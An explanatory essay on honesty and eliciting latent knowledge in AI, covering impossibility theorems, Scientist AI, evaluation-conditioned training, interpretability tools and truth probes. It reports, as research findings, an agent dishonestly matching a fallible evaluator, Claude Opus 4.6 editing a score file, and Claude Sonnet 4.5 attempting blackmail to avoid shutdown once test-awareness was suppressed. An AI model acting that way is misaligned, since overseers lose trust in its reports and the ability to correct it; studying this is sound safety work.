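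An honest answer can be false because the speaker has wrong information or a bad model of the world. For example, a football referee might rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, he makes a false call, but nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee might have perfect linesmen but ignore them because he believes they have taken bribes. His false calls are also honest, but he could have avoided them with the information he had.

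Theorem 4.1 covers the case where neither problem arises. If the agent's observations are enough to determine Y, its best guesses are always correct above some level of capability. Its honest policies are then exactly its truthful ones. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. In almost all environments of a certain kind, they showed, an agent can perform close to optimally under many changes to its environment only if its model is close to the true one. When the observations determine Y, the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1. Once the agent's error is small enough, its own model gives that answer a probability above one half, so it is the agent's best guess.

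Rewarding a capable agent for true answers therefore also rewards it for honest ones. But the developers can only reward answers that the evaluator judges to be true.

Theorem 5.1 is about evaluators whose mistakes the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always approves programs that crash when given an empty list. An agent that recognises this fault will expect the engineer to approve such a program, so it gets more reward by answering "correct" even though its own best guess is that the program is incorrect. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it always follows the policy with the highest average reward, whichever of the available conditions it faces. Every such agent will dishonestly give the engineer's answer here. The theorem doesn't cover random mistakes. If the truth is still the best prediction of the engineer's verdict, the agent still gets the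 most reward by being honest.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer judges every training example correctly but would be wrong about some code outside the training set. The proof compares an objective that rewards true verdicts with one that rewards matching the engineer. In training, both reward the same answers. An agent that is optimal for matching the engineer everywhere therefore has a perfect training record, so a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce it. When this agent receives code with a fault that the engineer would miss, it answers "correct", although "incorrect" is more probable according to its own model. The researchers call it an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator.

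The proof is short and follows the same reasoning as the SmartVault example, but it is more general. The developers may choose any training examples from the conditions available to them, and the evaluator may be one person, a committee with AI assistants or a computer program. If the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training, flawless feedback during training can't guarantee honesty unless something else in the training strategy favors an honest agent.

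### What the theorem leaves open

In the formal definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. Real training favours some outcomes over others. For example, networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simpler functions first. If somebody showed that honest answering is reliably the simpler option for some kind of network, the theorem would not apply to that kind. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering every strategy that uses feedback and depends only on behaviour, but the proof requires indifference. With its penalties, ARC tried to make training favour the honest reporter.

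A reward based on activations could also break the indifference, though training against a lie detector may teach a model to evade it. The theorem would still apply to training a model to confess its misbehaviour if nothing else favoured honesty and a fallible judge who saw only the model's outputs decided which confessions to reward.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of these variables. This rules out ontology mismatch. It makes the impossibility result more striking, since training can fail even when everyone uses the same concepts. But it also limits the positive result, Theorem 4.1, which links honesty to truth only for questions that mean the same thing to the agent and the developers. The researchers leave open what an honest answer would be if a question concerned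 something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

The theorem rules out certainty that an agent is honest, but it doesn't show that honest agents are unlikely, and a developer might accept a 99% chance. However, the theorem gives no way to estimate that chance, and a perfect training record doesn't help distinguish an honest agent from an evaluation simulator.

### The disinterested predictor

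In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop Bengio's earlier proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. They trace misalignment to training that rewards outputs for their effects, such as pleasing a user. Their predictor would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a prior and a fixed set of data. The consequences of its answers would not feed back into its training. It would be honest in the sense that its answers would be calibrated and serve no goal of its own.

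The data need preparation, which the researchers call contextualisation. If an engineer writes that a program is correct, the data record that the engineer made this claim, with details such as the source and date. Only things like direct measurements, completed computations, and proofs are recorded as plain fact. Users can then ask for the probability that the program is correct, rather than whether an engineer would call it correct. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much harm the answer might cause and withholds it if the risk is too high.

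Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers). Whether Theorem 5.2 applies to Scientist AI depends on the training objective. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that measures how far the predictor is from the correct Bayesian probabilities. An evaluation simulator would give the wrong probability for "this program is correct", so it would score worse than an honest predictor. If developers could build such an objective, the two would not score equally in training and the theorem would not apply.

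The design is hard to build because the data contain no plain statement of fact about whether a program is correct when it has a fault that nobody has found. The answer then depends on the prior and on what the predictor has learned "this program is correct" to mean. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the wording alone can't determine this meaning and that the rest of the evidence must do so. They list requirements for contextualisation but do not provide a finished algorithm. The design avoids having to reward honest answers, but it requires making a statement about a hidden fact mean what people intend, which is close to the original ELK problem.

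In a separate argument for safety, Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm. Such a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Predictors that do this should be very rare among all possible predictors, and training never rewards a predictor for the harm it would cause. The safety claim excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The argument seems stronger against hidden goals than against human simulation. A predictor that answers with what people would believe makes related mistakes on many questions because of a single shortcut, so such coordinated errors may not be so rare. The case against human simulation therefore depends mainly on contextualisation.

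### Describing a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the imperfect feedback but tells the model about the feedback's flaws by labeling each training example with a description of the evaluator. After training, the developers use a label for a better evaluator than any in the training data, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

The researchers tested this in two small experiments. In one, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to political questions, written from four viewpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then tested it on 1,350 new pairs of prompts with an "unbiased" label that it had not seen in training. Another Claude model judged whether Llama treated both sides equally.

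The other experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to decide whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and s for accepting one, with s varying from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", which ranged from 33% to 100% in training. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0%.

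| Measure | No label | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments and shuffled labels did not, so the benefit came from the labels' content. On the political questions, the method undid only part of the damage from the biased training. The original model was more even-handed than any of the trained ones, although it refused to answer more often. The results on sums varied widely. In six of nine training runs the model learnt to use the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

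The arithmetic test was also easier than ELK because some of its feedback rewarded honest verdicts on wrong sums. Whenever s was below 1, which was half the time, the model got a higher reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it. The labels let the model tell these cases apart, so it had already been rewarded for honest verdicts under the stricter labels before it saw the 0% label. Without labels, accepting and rejecting a wrong sum brought the same average reward, so training gave the model little incentive to change. In ELK, developers have no examples in which the feedback rewards the truth about things people can't check.

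Suppose the developers of the code checker label its training data "junior engineer", "senior engineer" and "expert panel", then deploy it with the label "evaluator who never makes mistakes". An honest agent would report its best guess about the code. Another agent might take the new label to mean a slightly better expert panel and make the errors such a panel would make. Both agents could fit all the training data, so a strategy that favors neither still has the problem in Theorem 5.2.

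The Alignment Research Center had raised this objection in 2022 to contest entries that trained a model on a series of increasingly careful evaluators. The model could learn to predict the judgements of an evaluator somewhat more careful than those in the series, who would still miss some tampering. If the data labelled each judgement with its evaluator, the model could learn how the labels related to the judgements in the real data, then behave badly when given a label that the real process could never produce. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses a similar worry, that a model might not take an implausible label seriously. It suggests that labels will still have some influence, but presents this as uncertain and does not claim to have solved the problem. It argues that describing how feedback works is easier than giving perfect feedback, so the method may improve the odds of honesty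 without guaranteeing it.

### Looking for the reason behind a good result

Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already begun to look inside the predictor for signs of something unusual. In November 2022, its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed taking a set of examples without tampering and finding the normal reason why the footage shows a diamond. That reason should be that the diamond stayed in the room. For each new plan, the developers would check whether the same reason explains the footage. If it doesn't, something is wrong, even if nobody can tell what. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the aim as using only the fact that tampering produces the footage differently from normal.

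Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early experimental test. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome happened. In some examples all the measurements are positive because the outcome happened, and in others because of tampering. A detector has to tell the two cases apart without labelled examples of successful tampering. Some techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none reached the best possible performance.

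*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) later tested the broader idea on language models, using model organisms that behaved normally in some contexts and abnormally in others. The detectors learnt from easy examples with correct labels and then had to flag abnormal behaviour. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. These experiments relied on statistical signs of unusual behaviour, whereas ARC wanted a explanation of why the model normally behaves as it does, which is more demanding.

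The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to heuristic explanations, which estimate how a computation will behave without proving it. These estimates typically start from the presumption that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC called making this presumption precise an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, in 2025 it adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a neural network's outputs better by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs.

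*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, illustrates the difference between sampling and ARC's kind of estimate. The example is to estimate what fraction of the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 600 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60%. ARC's kind of estimate initially presumes that the fraction is one half and that different numbers are unrelated. The 1,000 checked numbers then provide no information about the rest, so the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. If the true figure were far from 50%, there should be a structural reason, and finding it would correct the estimate.

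ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. That assumption fails in Theorem 5.2, because an evaluation simulator behaves perfectly until it meets a case that the evaluator would get wrong. ARC also plans to monitor a network throughout its training, because in the worst case a finished network could be so scrambled that no efficient analysis would reveal anything beyond its inputs and outputs.

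So far, ARC's methods work mainly on simple networks with random weights. The 2026 account calls mechanistic anomaly detection an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". Its author couldn't explain how the detection would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although some colleagues remained optimistic.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and set out its latest position in *Returning to ARC*. The plan is to find explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better training objective. The predictions might show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. The plan assumes that good explanations exist for everything a computation does, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that researchers can find them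 efficiently for neural networks, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

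## How interpretability breaks a model into parts

Most interpretability researchers, unlike those at ARC, study working language models and accept rougher explanations. Developers can already see such models "on the most basic level" (Hobbhahn and colleagues), because they have a copy of every weight and can record every activation, but they can't tell from these billions of numbers whether the model represents the diamond as stolen. Researchers therefore look for parts whose meaning people can state, then work out how those parts combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four steps: split the model into components, describe each component, trace how the components interact, and test the explanation by experiment.

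### Why single neurons mislead

The obvious components are neurons, which are the individual entries in the long list of intermediate numbers that each feed-forward block computes. In image-recognition networks, researchers found some neurons that each seemed to represent a single visual concept. But in language models, one neuron is often active for several unrelated concepts, so its value doesn't reveal which of them is present. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that each neuron contributes to many features.

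A very small case shows how this can work. Suppose a model has two neurons but needs to keep track of three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions. Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives that feature's reading. If only A is active, its reading is 1, and the readings for B and C are each −0.5. These negative readings are interference, and a cut-off that replaces every negative number with zero removes them.

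| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, each appears at only half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. The arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. Many concepts meet this condition, since most sentences have nothing to do with spiders or credit-card numbers. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere much less than they do in this example.

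The first neuron's value is 1 when A is active and −0.5 when either B or C is active. Someone who studies only this neuron can't tell B from C, although the two neurons together distinguish them.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns them from a large collection of recorded activations. It describes each activation x as a sum:

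x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + ε

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength on the current input, which is never negative. The error ε is whatever the sum fails to capture. There are usually many more features than entries in x, as superposition would suggest. In the basic version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the sum without the error. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises large total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few features describe any one activation. (The directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.) Raising λ gives shorter descriptions that miss more.

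Researchers then label each feature by looking at the passages of text in which it is most active. Ameisen and colleagues, who used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, made numerous labelling mistakes even in simple addition, where they could check every case. They thought one feature meant that a sum ended in 5, when it detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They expected labelling to be much harder for concepts such as subtle variations of refusal.

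Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completed with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. In a related failure, a specific feature covers some of a general feature's cases, and the general feature stops activating on them. The result is a feature like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". This would be a serious problem for anyone who relied on a single feature to detect lies, because that feature could be inactive during a lie if a narrower one covered that kind of lie.

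### From features to circuits

A feature describes part of what a model represents at one point in its computation. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. To find circuits, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of reproducing an activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and all later layers. Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", built from parts that people can often interpret.

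For each prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder missed. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

A = a × w

where a is how active the source is and w is the strength of its connection to the target. The researchers keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, fixed at their values from the original run. They do the same for the factors that rescale the activations. With these fixed, the input to each feature is simply the sum of its incoming arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

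*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", and features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" directly.

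Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed features in the original model. If the model used the Texas features to find the capital, changing them should alter the answer in a predictable way, but if they merely accompanied the answer, changing them would make no difference.

The researchers first suppressed groups of features. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model output the capitals of other states. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model output things that were not capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, recorded the California features, and substituted them for the Texas features while the model processed the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".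 A probe alone could not have shown that the model used Texas to find its answer.

The same technique showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features there and boosted features for a different word, the line ended differently. Making the same changes at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

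### What the graphs missed

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples were successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the rest was missing because the transcoder was inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error was 11.5% for a much smaller model with 18 layers. When they ran the smaller model's replacement without error nodes to correct it, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They had limited these prompts to cases where the original was right but not very confident.

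Sometimes the errors hid the whole explanation. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for software that steals passwords. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This didn't surprise them, because the text was so unlike the transcoder's usual input. But people may most need an explanation in unusual situations, such as a new kind of tampering.

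The graphs also leave out how the model decides which tokens to attend to. On a multiple-choice question about what year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The model identified 1945 as correct through its attention patterns, which the method holds fixed, so the graph linked the answer to the text of option B without showing how the model had identified it as correct.

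Ameisen and colleagues pointed out that even a transcoder that perfectly reproduced every activation in its training data could do so by a different mechanism from the model's, then go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. This is the reporter problem, with the replacement model in place of the reporter. Their interventions provided some reassurance. When they made the same change in the original model and in the version used for the graphs, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

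### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs take a lot of time to interpret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is much faster to use and produces a list of words. It is meant to identify concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so.

An older tool, the logit lens, takes the vector at some middle layer and converts it straight into token scores, as if it were the final vector. This often works in late layers but tends to produce gibberish in early ones, where the model represents things in different coordinates. The J-lens adds a translation step. Let h with subscripts ℓ and t be the vector at layer ℓ and token position t. The translation matrix for that layer is

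J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The quantity being averaged is a Jacobian, a grid of numbers that gives how much each entry of the final vector would change if someone slightly nudged each entry of the earlier one. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words the model may output later. The reading is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

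Here norm rescales the translated vector, W_U is the model's own matrix for turning a final vector into logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the list of words. On any one prompt, a concept might affect the output in a way specific to that text. Averaging over many unrelated prompts keeps the directions that generally make the model more likely to output a given word.

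*J-Space* (2026), a community explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The J-lens picked up an intermediate step in the model's reasoning as well as the words the model was about to produce.

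Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, with no negative strengths. They usually allow up to 25 directions, because about that many were active at once in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most. Together, those directions accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this means most of the variation from one activation to another lies elsewhere, not that the J-space contains 10% of the model's information.

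### Changing the J-space

A word on the list might have no influence on the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, compares this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test for this possibility, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

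They also tested whether the J-space had a special role or whether any representation of the concept would work as well. Without using the J-lens, they built a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, although it contained only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part did so on 28%, and on 6% when they also held the concept's J-space part at its original value so that later layers couldn't write the swapped concept back into it.

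The model can use one entry in the J-space for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not correspond to single tokens.

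Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks depended on the passage's language, but the model took that information from the J-space only for the first two.

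To find out what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to output, so that the ablation would disrupt its reasoning rather than just block its answer. The strongest version reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps replace some of what the J-space does.

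The last result suggests that models need to write out long calculations, which is encouraging for anyone who monitors their written reasoning. However, this need may shrink as models become able to do more computation before producing each token.

### How far the readings can be trusted

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory of human thought that inspired the research. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they welcomed the J-space as an important step for interpretability because it exposes assessments that the model leaves out of its output. They doubted that it holds 25 separate ideas, since several words may describe the same object or scene. The researchers then gave Claude long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held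 only about six of the words Claude had read at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, it held nearly the whole list after the first few words, including animals Claude had not yet read. Related words that appear together on the J-lens are therefore better read as one topic than as many thoughts.

People often invent explanations for their own behaviour, and a model's account of how it added two numbers can have little to do with how it added them. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar limitation, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. If they are right, someone could read it perfectly and learn only what the model could report about its reasoning, while the process that produced the answer ran outside the J-space.

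Even so, the J-lens has picked up things that the model's output did not mention. During a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared among the J-lens's top words. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored search results that an auditor had fabricated and gave no reason. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them, which suggests that the model took them for an attempt to manipulate it.

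A test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard it can be to interpret an intervention. The model played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. Words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared on the J-lens, but so did "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for words suggesting that the scenario was artificial. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. They concluded that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests in the same collection of commentaries that the intervention may mainly have stopped the model from writing words such as "test", and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still thought there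 was probably some real effect.

Nanda's group repeated parts of the research with an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the Jacobians. He reports that the core claims held up, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because his group made errors or the model was weaker. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one, possibly because the questions were too easy. He expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting explanations for odd behaviour but less useful for confirming them, with many false positives.

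Nanda considers it about as useful as sparse autoencoders, which he thinks are useful but limited and flawed. In 2025 his team had reported that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Probes have an advantage when people know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it, and much of the work on detecting truth and lies uses probes. But no one can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. Nanda was impressed by the fabricated search results because he would not have guessed the explanation himself.

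The J-lens's greatest weakness for honest communication may be that it produces words without showing how they are related. If "diamond", "thief" and "safe" appeared on the list, the owner of the SmartVault still wouldn't know whether the model represented the diamond as safe from the thief or the thief as having opened the safe. Natural language autoencoders can express such relationships in full sentences, but they require more compute and are more likely to confabulate. The J-lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, which would include many of the foreign concepts that worried Christiano and colleagues. A model that had practised some form of deception until it became automatic might also carry it out without using the J-space, just as the model continued the Spanish passage without it.

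### How much is still unexplained

No single figure measures how much of a frontier model researchers understand. The 21.7% error for Claude 3.5 Haiku covers only the output of its feed-forward blocks. It excludes attention patterns, and features count as captured even if nobody can say what they mean. The newer figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 measure the variance in its activations, at least 90% of which lies outside the J-space, though other methods can study some of that. When Gurnee and colleagues examined features from a sparse autoencoder, those outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping. Much of the remaining variance may therefore have little to do with what the model knows about the world, though nobody has shown this for all of it.

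There are gaps within the J-space too. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model has nothing reportable there or the lens can't detect it. Even in the larger models, swaps fail on about three in ten questions with an intermediate step. In the middle layers, where the J-lens works best, some of the top words make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens.

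## Reading what a model represents as true

A truth probe is meant to detect from a model's activations whether the model represents a whole statement, such as "The diamond is on the pedestal", as true. The J-lens, by contrast, produces a list of separate words.

### Training on labelled statements

Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activation at one layer, usually at the last token. They then look for a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones.

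Suppose activations had only two entries, with an average of (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction would be the difference between them, (2, 1). To score a new statement, researchers multiply its activation by this direction, entry by entry, and add the results. The two averages score 8 and 3, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 5.5. A statement with activation (2, 3) scores 7 and counts as true.

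Logistic regression, another common method, adjusts the direction w and a constant b until the probe's outputs fit the labels as well as possible:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, and the function σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe has no access to the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to scanning someone's brain while they consider a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether they believe it.

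The labels are the weak point, because researchers have to use statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or being easy to verify online. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but it is much harder to separate what is true from what people believe, and a probe that detects what people believe is a human simulator.

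Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can fully capture truth, based on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. For example, a probe is wrong whichever rating it gives the sentence "This probe rates this sentence false." But a probe could fail on such sentences and still be reliable about diamonds, so the overlap between truth and human belief is the more pressing problem.

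### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model represents as true without using labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and hoped that few other features of a model's activations would follow the same rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has five steps.

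1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Use a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call these p(yes) and p(no).
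5. Adjust the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
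|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To get an answer, Burns and colleagues averaged p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and counted anything above 0.5 as "yes". But the loss is the same if the probe has truth and falsehood reversed, as the last two rows show. In their tests, they tried both ways round and kept the more accurate one, which requires knowing some answers. They also described a way to work out which is correct without labels, using statements joined by "and".

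Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any bias towards one answer, was 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. In another test, closer to the purpose of ELK, the researchers began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This made little difference to most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, applied to the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

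### What else satisfies the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that tracks that property can achieve the best possible loss. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The paper also proves that for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way with the same loss (this proof uses a slightly corrected version of the loss).

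These theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could do the same with real activations. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tried making other features prominent. Using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

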